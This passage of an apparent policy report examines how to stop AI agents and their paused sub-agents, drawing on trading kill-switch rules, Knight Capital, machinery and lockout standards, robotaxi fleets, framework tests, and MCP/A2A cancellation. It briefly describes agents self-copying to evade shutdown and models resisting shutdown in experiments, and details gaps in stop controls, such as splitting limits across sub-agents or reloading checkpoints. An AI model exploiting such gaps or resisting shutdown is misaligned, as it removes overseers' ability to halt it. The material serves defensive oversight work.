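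A legal rule modelled on VERA would also need to require that each paused task have a record of the link under which it began, and that the software check that link before the task continues. The document checker may hold paused tasks from the screening system, and it remains an authorised agent because the other orchestrator still uses it. If the software checks only whether the agent is authorised, those tasks can resume.

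### Limits on the instances themselves

Reid and colleagues, of Australia's Gradient Institute, do not rely on permissions alone. They suggest three controls for sub-agents that might otherwise outlive their supervisor:

- **Recursive shutdown.** When an orchestrator shuts down, it signals its sub-agents to shut down as well.
- **A limited lifespan.** Each agent has a time limit, so that it shuts down automatically if it becomes orphaned.
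- **Population and resource caps.** The platform limits how many sub-agents can exist at once, how often they can call other services and how much computing they can use.

Recursive shutdown is meant to prevent orphans, but an orchestrator that crashes may never send the signal. The time limit and the caps reduce the damage when that happens.

A lifespan limit and a cap on sub-agents would both need adjusting for dormant instances. A lifespan that counts only running time would never end for an instance that is waiting for approval, so the clock should keep running during a pause. Applicants' cases could then lapse because a recruiter was on holiday, so the system should warn someone before the limit expires. A cap that counts only running sub-agents would exclude the employer's 150 paused ones, and a colleague could wake them in batches without exceeding it. A separate limit on paused instances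 would prevent such a backlog.

Reid and colleagues also consider a much worse case, in which an agent copies itself, obtains its own computing power and evades shutdown. Caps on resources and spending could partly contain it, but nobody has the authority to enforce a shutdown across the open internet. Identity rules are also weakest there. Reid and colleagues draw on Chan and colleagues to compare agent identity with website security, where Let's Encrypt automatically issues free certificates to almost any site. No comparable issuer exists for agents. Regulating credentials is therefore more promising among companies that already know one another.

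### Work that other systems have already accepted

The main objection to this view is that revoking permissions does not stop work that another system has already accepted, such as a rejection letter in the mail queue. Cancelling every credential in a branch does not release a reservation or undo a payment that another company has prepared.

Reid and colleagues give an example in which a permission changes too late. A company authorises a purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During the negotiation, which takes several days, a manager notices the limit is wrong and corrects it to $10,000. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. A second check just before the purchase would have prevented this. After the deal closes, revoking the agent's credentials no longer helps, and the company has to use the marketplace's dispute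 process.

Supporters can reply that revocation should also cover accepted work. Zhu and Wang would require the system to drain that work (let it finish while admitting no more), fence it (block it from taking effect) or rebind it (place it under a new, valid authority). The employer could let the harmless reminders go out, block the rejection letters and put an interview booking under a recruiter's authority. Reid and colleagues also suggest a clearance period before a transaction becomes final, which would give people time to choose among these options.

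This is a good reply where the other companies cooperate. Zhu and Wang's method applies to a declared set of providers, so it cannot recall a letter that has already gone to a mail service outside that set. The employer may no longer need a complete list of its instances, but it does need a list of every outside queue that can hold their work, and a contract that lets it block or cancel that work.

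## How rules for trading, machinery and vehicle fleets treat linked and idle systems

Revoking a sender's credentials will not recall a rejection letter that an outside mail service has already accepted. Financial regulators have dealt with a similar problem for years. A trading program can send thousands of orders that wait at an exchange until another trader accepts them, and these orders can still become trades after the program shuts down. EU law therefore requires trading firms to be able to cancel waiting orders as well as stop the program that sent them.

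Factories and driverless taxi companies have related problems with linked machines and with machines that restart by themselves. The trading rules apply directly to AI agents that trade, and the machinery rules to agents that form part of a machine's controls. For a system that screens CVs, all of these rules are only analogies, but they are still useful because legislators have had to write them in detail and some companies have already broken them.

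### Cancelling orders that are waiting at an exchange

The main EU rule is Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*. In an emergency, a firm that trades by algorithm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues it uses. This "kill functionality" covers orders from the firm's traders, trading desks and clients. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order it has sent.

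This tracing duty lets a firm cancel one malfunctioning algorithm's orders and leave the others in place. With an equivalent record, the employer in the invented CV-screening system could cancel the 150 recommendations from the faulty run without cancelling the reminders to applicants.

*Kill functionality* (2017), a published answer from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), explains that a firm can combine switches with procedures rather than wire one button to every system. A single decision must be able to trigger the immediate withdrawal of all orders or any subset of them. This supports the argument that a written procedure could satisfy the stop duty in the AI Act, although ESMA was interpreting a different law.

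Cancelling orders does not stop the algorithm, which could then send new ones. The European Commission's regulation therefore also requires arrangements for shutting down an algorithm or a whole trading system, and for managing the orders and positions left behind. The firm must test these arrangements every year, and the shutdown must not create disorderly trading conditions. This last requirement is more informative than the AI Act's undefined "safe state" because it considers how the shutdown affects other people, not only whether the program has halted.

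The regulation also has a rule on restarting. The firm must limit how many times an algorithm can apply the same strategy. When the algorithm reaches the limit, the trading system switches off "until re-enabled by a designated staff member". Perez found that none of the AI stop requirements he surveyed fully explains when a system may resume. The trading rule at least makes a designated person responsible for the restart, though only after stops triggered by this limit.

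### Clients, suppliers and exchanges

Trading often involves several companies, as the CV-screening system does. Some brokers let clients send orders to an exchange under the broker's trading code. This is called direct electronic access. The broker must run every client order through controls that only the broker can change, and must be able to stop a client's orders or withdraw the client's access. If the client passes its access to its own customers, the broker must be able to tell those customers' orders apart, but does not have to know who the customers are.

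This last requirement would work well for sub-agents. A company that gives an outside agent access to its systems could require a separate label on each sub-agent's requests. It could then block one sub-agent without knowing which firm built it or what model it uses.

Suppliers are a harder problem because a trading firm may rent an algorithm that runs on someone else's servers. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) recommends that the firm keep the "unconditional capacity to monitor, suspend, or terminate" the trading, without depending on the supplier's consent or intervention. The AI Act's rule on supplier agreements is much less specific, but ESMA's briefing is not binding. The briefing also accepts that a firm without direct control of a system can meet some technical requirements through a contract with the supplier.

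Exchanges have to be able to cancel orders too. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), as adopted, a trading venue must operate its own kill function and use it in three situations:

- A member asks for its orders to be cancelled because it is technically unable to delete them itself.
- The order book contains erroneous duplicates.
- The venue's operator or a public authority has initiated a suspension.

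The first of these would be most useful for agent systems. Suppose the employer's agent program has crashed with 40 rejection letters in an outside mail queue. An equivalent rule would require the mail service to cancel the letters when the employer calls, even though the employer's own stop function no longer works. The AI Act places no such duty on a company that merely holds an agent's pending work.

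### How the trading rules apply to AI agents

According to ESMA, AI-based trading is not currently a high-risk use under the AI Act, although the list of high-risk uses is reviewed annually. The Act's stop duty therefore does not apply to an agent that trades shares. The trading rules do apply, although neither MiFID II nor the Delegated Regulation made under it specifically mentions AI. Oddly, this makes the stop duty for agents that buy shares more detailed than the one for agents that reject job applicants.

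These rules still apply to an agent when a human approves its orders. ESMA considers the trading algorithmic because the computer has still determined each order's price, timing or quantity, and it rejects some firms' argument that requiring a trader to authorise each order changes this. A system that only tells a trader about an opportunity falls outside the definition of algorithmic trading, provided that the execution is not algorithmic either.

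The rules on algorithmic trading cover an agent that prepares an order and waits for approval, but the kill function only covers orders that the firm has submitted to a trading venue. The firm could cancel all of those orders, and a trader could still approve the paused one ten minutes later. The firm's shutdown arrangements ought to prevent this, but the regulation does not specifically require those arrangements to block paused work. It is the most detailed of these stop rules, yet it does not expressly deal with paused instances like the employer's 150.

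The rules work better for tasks that a program has divided up. Trading programs often split a large "parent" order into many smaller "child" orders. Suppose a firm wants to buy 10,000 shares in lots of 100, but a faulty loop makes the program send 150 lots. Each lot is within any sensible limit, but the firm has bought 15,000 shares. ESMA expects firms to check the parent order, the child orders and the running total, partly to catch such loops. It also warns that traders should not be able to get around a block by splitting the blocked order.

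An orchestrator could evade a limit on individual agents in the same way. If each sub-agent may send 20 emails, 195 sub-agents may together send 3,900. A limit on the whole run would have to count emails from every sub-agent, including any that paused and resumed days later.

American regulators have been less specific about AI. FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, confirms in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) that existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. The report warns that agents may act beyond the user's intended authority, and suggests that firms consider how to track and restrict what agents do. Its suggestions for agents do not cover how to halt them or when they may resume.

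The US market-access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires a different kind of control. Brokers must have controls reasonably designed to reject orders before they reach the market if the orders would exceed set credit or capital limits, or appear to be erroneous or duplicates. These financial controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The rule does not mention cancelling orders already sent.

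A check on orders just before they reach the market works whichever program sent them, including one that everyone at the firm has forgotten. This approach is close to the view that the law should require firms to withdraw permissions rather than stop instances. In 2012 one large American broker lost hundreds of millions of dollars because it did not have an adequate check at that point.

### Knight Capital and the unused code

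Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what happened there in its 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

One of Knight's systems split parent orders into child orders and sent them to exchanges. It contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. Power Peg originally had a counter that made it stop once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

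In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting in an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth. Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check.

On the morning of 1 August, the system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", starting at about 8:01, almost an hour and a half before the market opened. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When trading began, orders with the reused flag reached the eighth server and activated the old function, which kept sending child orders because it had no counter. Another part of Knight's software detected that the parent orders were complete but did not relay this.

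| Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 | |
|---|---|
| Parent orders that the old code processed | 212 |
| Time until Knight stopped sending orders | About 45 minutes |
| Trades that resulted | More than 4 million, in 154 stocks |
| Shares traded | More than 397 million |
| Knight's loss | More than $460 million |

Knight's attempt to fix the problem made it worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Those servers still contained Power Peg, so incoming orders began to activate it there too.

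Going back to an earlier version is a common response to faulty software, but at Knight the earlier version was the dangerous one. The same could happen with agents. An employer that responds to unfair scoring by restoring last month's agent program may also restore last month's timers and subscriptions, along with instances that staff thought they had retired. Moving operations to an earlier version, as the AI Kill Switch Act suggests, would need a check for these.

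Power Peg was idle, but it could still reach the market, and a trigger existed that could start it. It was not a dormant agent instance, because it had no task of its own and no memory of earlier work. But an agent system could go wrong in much the same way if a developer reused an old webhook address and a forgotten instance was still listening to it.

The SEC identified several missing controls:

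- Knight did not compare the orders leaving the system with those that had entered it.
- It had no procedure for halting the system when the system behaved abnormally.
- The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding the limit did not stop any orders.
- Senior staff could see the positions growing, but their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits.
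- Technicians had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

A European kill function probably would not have saved Knight by itself, because it cancels orders that are still waiting, and exchanges were executing millions of Knight's orders. Knight needed an automatic limit at the last point before orders reached the market, and someone with clear instructions to disconnect.

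The case also shows how a rule can exist mainly on paper. The market-access rule had applied, at least in part, for more than a year. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule, but the review did not consider what would happen if this system malfunctioned. Ten months before the failure, a Knight trading desk had mistakenly continued to use data from a weekend test when the market opened on Monday, and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not check whether others could act on stale data. An agent that resumes after a month with old instructions poses much the same risk.

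Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. In Europe, ESMA and national regulators reviewed firms' controls on outgoing orders in 2024, two years after a flash crash in Nordic markets. They found that most firms had such controls, but their practices often differed and were "not always robust".

### Stopping linked machines and keeping them stopped

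Legislators wrote rules for linked machines long before computers. Perez notes that in 1893 the US Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes, so that a train's engineer "can control its speed". One control in the locomotive works these brakes along the train, so nobody has to climb from car to car to apply them by hand.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, has a modern version of this idea. As adopted, it applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive with very similar stop rules. Where machines work together, the stop controls must also be able to stop related equipment if it would be dangerous to keep it running. The manufacturer therefore has to consider what the machine is connected to, but the controls do not have to stop everything. On a packaging line, the emergency stop would have to halt a conveyor that feeds a cutting blade but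 could leave the lights on.

The same test would work fairly well for the employer's instances. The sub-agents that score CVs would have to stop, along with any paused recommendations that came from the faulty scoring. A reminder about a missing document could still go out if it was unrelated to the fault.

After an emergency stop, the stop command must stay in force until somebody deliberately releases the emergency stop device. Releasing it must not restart the machine, only allow a person to restart it as a separate step. For agents, this would mean that lifting a stop should not resume the 150 paused instances or set off timers that expired during the stop. Somebody would first lift the stop and then decide which instances may continue.

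As an exception, machines in automatic mode may restart without anyone's intervention if this does not create a hazard. Providers of agents would want the same exception, since agents are useful largely because they work unattended. It should be narrow enough to exclude a timer that resumes the scoring that prompted the stop, though it could cover one that sends a harmless reminder.

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. The third column is an analogy and not part of the standard.

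| Category | What happens to the machine | Equivalent for an agent instance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Its motors lose power immediately | The agent program ends the instance and revokes its credentials at once, even in the middle of a step |
| 1 | It comes to a controlled stop, then loses power | The instance completes or undoes its current step, then loses its credentials |
| 2 | It comes to a controlled stop and keeps its power | The instance pauses and keeps its credentials |

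Category 2 describes most dormant instances fairly well, but the standard requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1. If the law treated agents in the same way, the employer would have to cut off their credentials in an emergency as well as pause them. Category 1 would usually be better than category 0 for agents because it lets them finish their current step, which avoids problems such as an interview invitation with no room booked. The system would need a time limit so that a faulty instance could not delay the stop indefinitely.

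The Machinery Regulation allows an ordinary stop to leave the power on for operational reasons, but the machine must then monitor and maintain the stopped condition. This would be a good rule for AI instances that are waiting for approval. Under it, a paused instance with live credentials would need software that keeps checking that the instance is still paused.

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's lockout standard, 29 CFR 1910.147, protects workers who service machines that could start unexpectedly or release stored energy. Workers shut the machine down, disconnect it from its energy sources and attach locks so that nobody can reconnect it. They then release any stored energy, for example in a spring or a pressurised pipe, and verify that the machine is isolated before they begin work. Ordinarily, only the worker who attached a lock may remove it.

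Pressing a machine's stop button does not count as disconnecting its power, because the button works only through the control circuit, and a fault in that circuit could restart the machine. Telling an orchestrator to stop its sub-agents has a similar weakness. Revoking credentials at the database is closer to disconnecting the power.

In an agent system, the equivalent of stored energy would include timers, queued messages and retry records. An employer investigating the faulty scoring could block the instances from resuming, clear or hold everything that might wake them, and then try to wake one to confirm that the block works. The person in charge of the investigation would control when the block is lifted. The standard lets an employer remove an absent worker's lock under a documented procedure, and an agent system would need a similar procedure for when the investigator is away.

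Lockout has limits as a model. It generally covers servicing and not normal production, so it would fit an investigation better than an everyday pause. The standard also applies only to "unexpected" startup, and in 1996 a federal appeals court held that this excluded machines that clearly warned workers before starting. An employer could similarly argue that a start set by timer for nine o'clock is not unexpected, so a rule for agents would be better without the word.

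### Stopping or redirecting a fleet of vehicles

A driverless taxi company is more like a company running many AI agents than a factory is. It has hundreds of vehicles running similar software, and at any moment some are carrying passengers while others are parked or charging.

California's Assembly Bill 1777, signed in 2024, lets emergency officials order a company's whole fleet of driverless vehicles away from an area. From July 2026, an official can send the company a message that marks out the area, for example around a fire. Within two minutes, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area. The law covers vehicles, so it would apply to an AI agent only if the agent was driving or dispatching them.

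The official does not need to know how many vehicles the company has or where they are. An instruction to avoid an area also works for a car that is parked across town and sets off ten minutes later. A stop command for agents could work the same way, by naming what is off limits instead of which agents must stop. The employer could declare the applicant database closed to all scoring, and the order would apply to an instance that became active the next morning.

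Stopping a whole fleet can cause serious trouble, though. On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco put traffic lights out across much of the city. Many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo later said that its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send remote staff a request for confirmation first. So many requests came in at once that the staff fell behind.

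Waiting for a person is a sensible precaution for one car, but it becomes a problem when hundreds do it at once. The employer's 150 paused instances similarly depend on a recruiter, and a stop that sent every running instance to the approval list would lengthen the queue. The recruiter might then approve instances in bulk to clear it. A stop plan should therefore estimate how many decisions it will create and who will make them.

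Moving to a supposedly safe state can also do harm. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The taxi stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. A car should normally pull over after a collision, but the software had not detected that she was underneath. A category 1 stop for agents would carry a milder version of this risk, because the last step an instance completes before stopping may be the harmful one.

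### What would carry over to dormant agents

Several of these rules could apply to agent systems with little change. An auditor could test each of them.

| Rule to borrow | Version for agents | Test |
|---|---|---|
| One decision withdraws any or all orders (trading) | One decision stops the whole system, or every instance from one faulty run | Stop a single run and check that other work continues |
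| The exchange cancels orders if the member cannot (trading) | A company that holds an agent's pending work cancels it on request | Shut down the agent program, then ask the mail service to cancel a test letter |
| Limits cover parent and child orders together (trading) | Limits count the actions of all sub-agents in a run | Divide a forbidden task among ten sub-agents |
| Releasing the stop does not restart the machine (machinery) | Lifting a stop wakes nothing until a named person approves it | Let a timer expire during a stop, then lift the stop |
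| Workers verify isolation before they begin (lockout) | Staff try to wake a blocked instance before they rely on the block | Repeat the attempt after restoring an older version of the agent program |

The last test comes from Knight's experience, and it is probably the one that companies are most likely to skip.

Other features of these fields will be harder to apply to AI agents. Trading firms reach an exchange through a limited number of controlled connections, and the exchange can identify the member behind every order. But an AI agent may act through email, a web browser, a payment service and another company's agent. A single control point would work well for an agent that only uses the employer's applicant database, but much less well for one that can browse the internet.

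An unexecuted order is also unusually easy to cancel because it has a standard format and nobody has relied on it yet. A trading firm's kill function covers only unexecuted orders, and the firm can usually sell shares it did not want. Half of an AI agent's work, however, may consist of promises to people, and cancelling an interview hurts an applicant who has already bought a train ticket. Trading venues must also be able to cancel completed trades if certain of their own systems malfunction, but an employer has no equivalent way to reverse a rejection after the applicant has taken another job.

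Machinery rules depend on the machine staying in one place, so that a worker can walk around a press, count its power supplies and lock each one. An AI checkpoint can exist in three forgotten backups, and locking one copy does not affect the other two. Vehicle rules also cover equipment that is easy to track, since a taxi company always knows roughly how many cars it owns and no car can start another one.

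## Whether a stop command reaches sub-agents and paused work

A stop command may have to pass through several layers of sub-agents before it reaches the one about to act. The most detailed evidence on how far such commands get is in *Stop Means Stop*, a July 2026 paper by Sajjad Khan, an independent researcher. Khan tested six open-source frameworks for building agents. The main tests did not use a language model, because they concerned the framework and not the model's choices. Each test ran a tiny workflow with one stop control and a stand-in for a real action, such as sending an email, and checked whether the action happened when it should not have.

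A stop control passes if it meets these conditions:

- While the system waits for a person's approval, no action that needs approval takes place.
- An action that the person rejects never takes place.
- When paused work resumes, no action takes place twice.
- Once the system has reported a cancellation or a timeout, nothing more from that run takes effect.

An action counts as taken once the tool can no longer cancel it, for example when the tool has handed an email over for delivery. The conditions do not require anyone to undo earlier actions.

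None of the frameworks formally guarantees all of this. Khan infers the conditions from the names of the controls, the documentation and the advice developers give one another, and does not say whether each failure is a bug or a deliberate design. That distinction matters to framework developers but not to a recruiter who has pressed stop. It probably also makes little difference under Article 14 of the AI Act, because the article is about what the overseer can do.

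### Failures in the six frameworks

The most serious failure happens while approval is pending. Frameworks often run several branches of a workflow at once. When one branch asks for approval, the framework suspends it, but the other branches in the same step continue. Suppose a sub-agent in the hypothetical CV-screening system asks a recruiter to approve a rejection, and a parallel branch sends the rejection letter. The letter goes out while the recruiter is still reading the request, and denying the request afterwards does not recall it.

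The framework finishes the whole step before it asks anyone for approval, so a recruiter who responded faster could not prevent this. In one demonstration, a real web request reached its destination about half a second before the scripted rejection. The same failure occurred in all five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action. The sixth, CrewAI, asks for a person's comments only after a tool has run.

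This failure has a fairly precise boundary, at least in LangGraph. Khan generated 1,000 random workflows and sorted their actions by position relative to the approval request:

| Position of the action | Actions that went ahead during the pause |
|---|---|
| Parallel to the approval request, in the same step | 577 of 577 |
| Parallel to the approval request, in a later step | 0 of 331 |
| After the approval in the workflow | 0 of 363 |

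A LangGraph developer can therefore avoid the problem by putting a sensitive action after the approval instead of beside it. But the developer has to know this, and Khan found no framework documentation that mentions it.

Resuming a paused agent can also make it repeat actions it has already taken. Khan confirmed that both the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph repeat actions from just before the pause. If each of the employer's 150 paused sub-agents had emailed an applicant just before asking for approval, resuming them all could send 150 duplicate emails. LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and OpenAI's Agents SDK avoid this by saving completed work and not repeating it.

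Cancellation often fails if a tool is already working. In all five Python frameworks, Khan cancelled a run while a tool was busy on a worker thread, a separate strand of the program that Python cannot interrupt. The framework reported the cancellation, but the tool still finished and its action took effect. When Khan rewrote the tool so that Python could interrupt it, the three frameworks that ran this version stopped properly. LangGraph's JavaScript version failed even with an interruptible tool. Whether cancellation works depends on how a developer wrote each tool, which the person cancelling the run cannot see.

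Results varied most for timeouts. OpenAI's Agents SDK does not allow a time limit on a tool that it cannot interrupt, which is inconvenient for developers but avoids giving them a limit that would not stop the tool. CrewAI reports the timeout only after the tool has finished, so its time limit does not prevent the action.

| Framework | Action during an approval pause | Repeated action on resuming | Action after cancellation | Action after a timeout |
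|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | With tools it cannot interrupt | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | With tools it cannot interrupt | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | With tools it cannot interrupt | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | With tools it cannot interrupt | No |
| CrewAI | Cannot ask beforehand | Not measured | With tools it cannot interrupt | Yes, before it reports the timeout |

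The Python version of LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework have no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan imposed a deadline from outside.

Khan ranks a late action after cancellation below the approval failure because it usually comes from a single tool call. But if all 20 of the employer's active sub-agents are using a tool when the recruiter presses stop, 20 more actions could follow.

Khan did not test the most important case for dormant instances in any of the frameworks, which is cancelling a run and then trying to resume one of its sub-agents from a checkpoint. A sub-agent that resumed and acted after the cancellation would violate the last of the four conditions, but the study does not show which frameworks would allow this.

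### Live models and public incidents

Khan also connected real models to LangGraph, to see whether they would trigger the approval failure without anyone scripting it. The experiment used three tasks on which models tend to request a sensitive action and a harmless lookup in the same turn. The workflow put the approval request on one branch and the sensitive action on another. The action went ahead during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs:

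| Model | Runs with an action during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 0 of 300 |

Whenever a model combined the two requests, the framework carried out the sensitive action before anyone could decide. The differences in the table therefore come from how often each model combined them, and LangGraph was equally unreliable with all the models. GPT-4o had similar results in two other frameworks, with 121 of 300 runs in LlamaIndex Workflows and 143 of 300 in LangGraph.js.

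The 18% figure doesn't measure how often approvals fail in practice, because Khan chose tasks that bring out the problem, and the workflow had the layout that had proved unsafe in the 1,000 random workflows. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and newer models may order their requests differently.

The evidence from more ordinary tasks is mixed. Khan examined 431 turns in which models used tools on a third-party customer-service benchmark. The models mostly requested lookups together and actions one at a time. In the 71 turns where they requested a sensitive action, they never requested a harmless lookup as well. But GPT-4o requested two sensitive actions together in 9 of its 52 such turns.

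Some tasks make this much more likely. Khan wrote five that needed two separate actions, such as releasing new software and announcing it, and GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. Rejecting an applicant and then emailing them is a task of the same kind. Such tasks also appear in the benchmark, where 45 of the 115 retail tasks and 15 of the 50 airline tasks need at least two changes to records.

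For evidence from real users, Khan searched the websites where they report faults in the six frameworks, and found 13 incidents that directly matched the failures:

- Six were actions or steps that ran again when work resumed.
- Five were problems with several approval requests pending at once.
- Two were cancelled work that continued. In one of these, a LangGraph workflow nested inside another did not stop. In the other, part of a LlamaIndex workflow ran to the end after a cancellation or timeout.

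Other users complained that a cancellation had not reached the deepest active agent, which is the problem an orchestrator with many sub-agents would have. Khan did not count these complaints because they reflected confusion about what cancelling should do rather than a reproducible fault.

The incidents confirm that resuming and cancelling go wrong outside the laboratory. No user reported that an action had gone ahead while they were deciding whether to approve it, so the evidence doesn't confirm the approval failure as directly. Khan suggests that people might not notice, or might blame the tool, which is plausible but hard to check. The reports come from only three projects, mostly the one with the largest public tracker, so they can't show how often these failures happen.

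The study does not measure how often stop controls fail in everyday business use. It also excludes closed platforms hosted by companies such as cloud providers, because Khan could not install measuring code inside them. An employer that rents a hosted agent service would have to ask the vendor for equivalent tests.

### A gate between agents and their tools

Khan proposes fixing this with a separate program called SoundGate. Before a tool acts, it sends the gate a label for the run and another for the action, and it proceeds only if the gate replies with a release. The gate refuses if someone has cancelled the run, if it has already released the same action, or if a person has rejected the action. If the action needs approval, the gate holds it until someone decides. The framework's branches still run in parallel, but their actions have to wait for the gate's release.

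In Khan's tests, the gate stopped every failure found in the six frameworks, and none of the 1,200 live runs with it produced an action during the pause. The gate also let legitimate work through. In 20 customer-service tasks with automatic approval, it released all 20 changes the agent requested and added about a thousandth of a second to each.

All of this works only if every tool that can affect the outside world goes through the gate. If a developer forgets to connect a tool, it acts as it did before, and nobody gets a warning. The connecting code is only about 22 lines for each Python framework tested, but finding every such tool in a company's software could take much longer than writing the code. Khan therefore recommends setting the operating system to block tools from reaching any network address except the gate's. A forgotten tool then fails with an error that someone will notice.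 Tools that act by changing shared files need a separate restriction.

The gate's list of cancelled runs is its most useful part for dormant instances. The list can survive a crash, so if an instance later resumes under a cancelled run's label, the gate would still refuse its actions. As with an expired credential, the instance might start but could not do much. Someone could probably bypass this by accident, though, by loading the checkpoint as a new run. The gate treats different run labels as unrelated, so it would treat that run's actions as new. To prevent this, the checkpoint would have to include the label, and restoring the checkpoint would have to preserve it.

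Framework makers could also fix the approval failure themselves, either by making every branch that can act wait for the decision, which would slow the system down, or by building in a check like SoundGate's. A legal requirement should therefore specify the result and let developers choose the mechanism. The model should not control that mechanism, because some models have resisted shutdown in laboratory experiments.

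### Cancellation in MCP and A2A

The employer cannot make the assessment firm's four instances use its gate. It has to send the firm a stop request, and the common protocols for such requests do not guarantee that the work will stop.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. When a tool's work takes a long time, the program providing the tool can give the agent a task number for checking progress. The protocol's *Tasks* specification requires the program to acknowledge a request to cancel, but the program is "not obligated to actually stop the work". After the acknowledgement, the task may still show as working, and it may end as completed.

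The agent's side may also delete everything it holds about the task as soon as it sends the request, without checking what happened. This is convenient for developers but makes auditing harder. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, says the protocol's July 2026 revision removed the command for listing tasks. An employer that has deleted its task numbers therefore has no standard command to find which tasks are still open.

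The Model Context Protocol's draft rules are somewhat stronger for shorter requests. The provider should stop work when it receives a cancellation, but may ignore it if the request cannot be cancelled. If the agent is connected over the web, closing the connection counts as cancelling. A long-running task, however, is meant to survive a lost connection, so the employer could not stop one by unplugging its own server.

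Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for communication between agents, including agents that different companies run. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists as a goal that agents can work together without access to one another's internal state, memory or tools. This protects the assessment firm's secrets, but it also means the employer can only ask the firm's agents to stop. According to Google Cloud's reference *Package a2a.v1*, a caller that sends the cancel command should, "if supported", expect no more updates about the task, but an agent that has stopped sending updates may still be working.

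Zhu and Wang also read the A2A specification as describing an attempt to cancel. They defend this design because a remote task may already be irreversible. For example, if the firm's agent has just submitted an applicant's score, the honest reply is that it is too late to cancel. A guarantee that every task can be stopped would therefore sometimes be false.

Passing a cancellation down to sub-agents can be optional too. Under the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents, the recipient of a cancellation "MAY" cancel the request's nested activities, so software can follow the rule and still leave every sub-agent running.

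A message that arrives safely may still achieve little. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) reports a test in which 112 of 225 tool calls still took effect after a receiver had acknowledged and stored a withdrawal of permission, because the researchers had deliberately cut the receiver's connection to half of the control points. An employer should therefore not accept an acknowledgement as evidence that the firm's agents have stopped. Its contract with the firm could set a deadline for stopping and require the firm to report each task's final status, including any action that it could not prevent. Neither protocol prohibits or requires such terms.

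### Whether ending a parent ends its children

Developers who find agent frameworks unreliable can run agents on a durable-execution tool, which saves a long job's progress so that the job survives crashes. These tools have explicit rules for jobs that start other jobs, and the rules in two of the best-known tools, Temporal and Microsoft's Azure Durable Functions, are nearly opposite.

Temporal forcibly ends a child job when its parent completes, fails or times out, unless the developer chooses one of the two alternatives described in Temporal's *Parent Close Policy*. Temporal can send the child a request to cancel, which gives it a chance to clean up, or leave it alone. The developer can choose separately for each child.

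The default ends sub-agents when their parent is stopped, but it also ends them when the parent finishes normally, which is awkward for dormant ones. Suppose the employer's orchestrator finishes handing out CVs at three o'clock, while 150 sub-agents are still waiting for a recruiter's approval. All 150 would end at three, and their recommendations would never reach anyone. The developer could keep the orchestrator open until the last approval or exempt the 150 from the default, but a later stop command to the orchestrator would not reach exempted sub-agents. Paused sub-agents are therefore among the most likely to lose the default's protection.

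A parent can also receive a misleading report that a child has been cancelled. Temporal's Java library has had a setting that reports a child's cancellation to the parent immediately, although the cancellation request may never reach the child if the parent exits first. Temporal suggests combining this setting with the rule that sends children a request to cancel.

If someone terminates a parent job in Azure Durable Functions, the child jobs and individual steps it started still run to completion. Microsoft warns in its guide to managing jobs that termination "doesn't currently propagate". Microsoft (2024) added an option to one of its programming libraries that terminates child jobs at every level in at least some setups, but developers have to select it.

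Azure's commands to terminate or suspend a job don't take effect immediately. They join a queue with the job's other operations, so a person has to check the job's status to find out whether it has stopped. If a message, such as an approval, arrives before the job is ready for it, Azure stores it until the job can use it. An approval that a recruiter gave before a stop might therefore take effect after the stop ends, when the recruiter has good reason to reconsider it.

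Durable execution does not solve the problems with work already in progress. Khan ran the same kinds of test on Temporal, which clearly improved on LangGraph by not repeating completed actions when work resumed. But an action on a parallel branch still went ahead during an approval pause. Khan does not say this contradicts Temporal's documentation, because nothing there implies that waiting on one branch pauses the others.

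Cancelling a tool worked in Temporal if the tool regularly reported that it was still active, because Temporal delivers the cancellation in reply to those reports. A tool that sent no reports finished its action even after the cancellation. Developers who want a working stop button on Temporal therefore have to add these reports to every slow tool.

### Which of the 200 instances would have stopped

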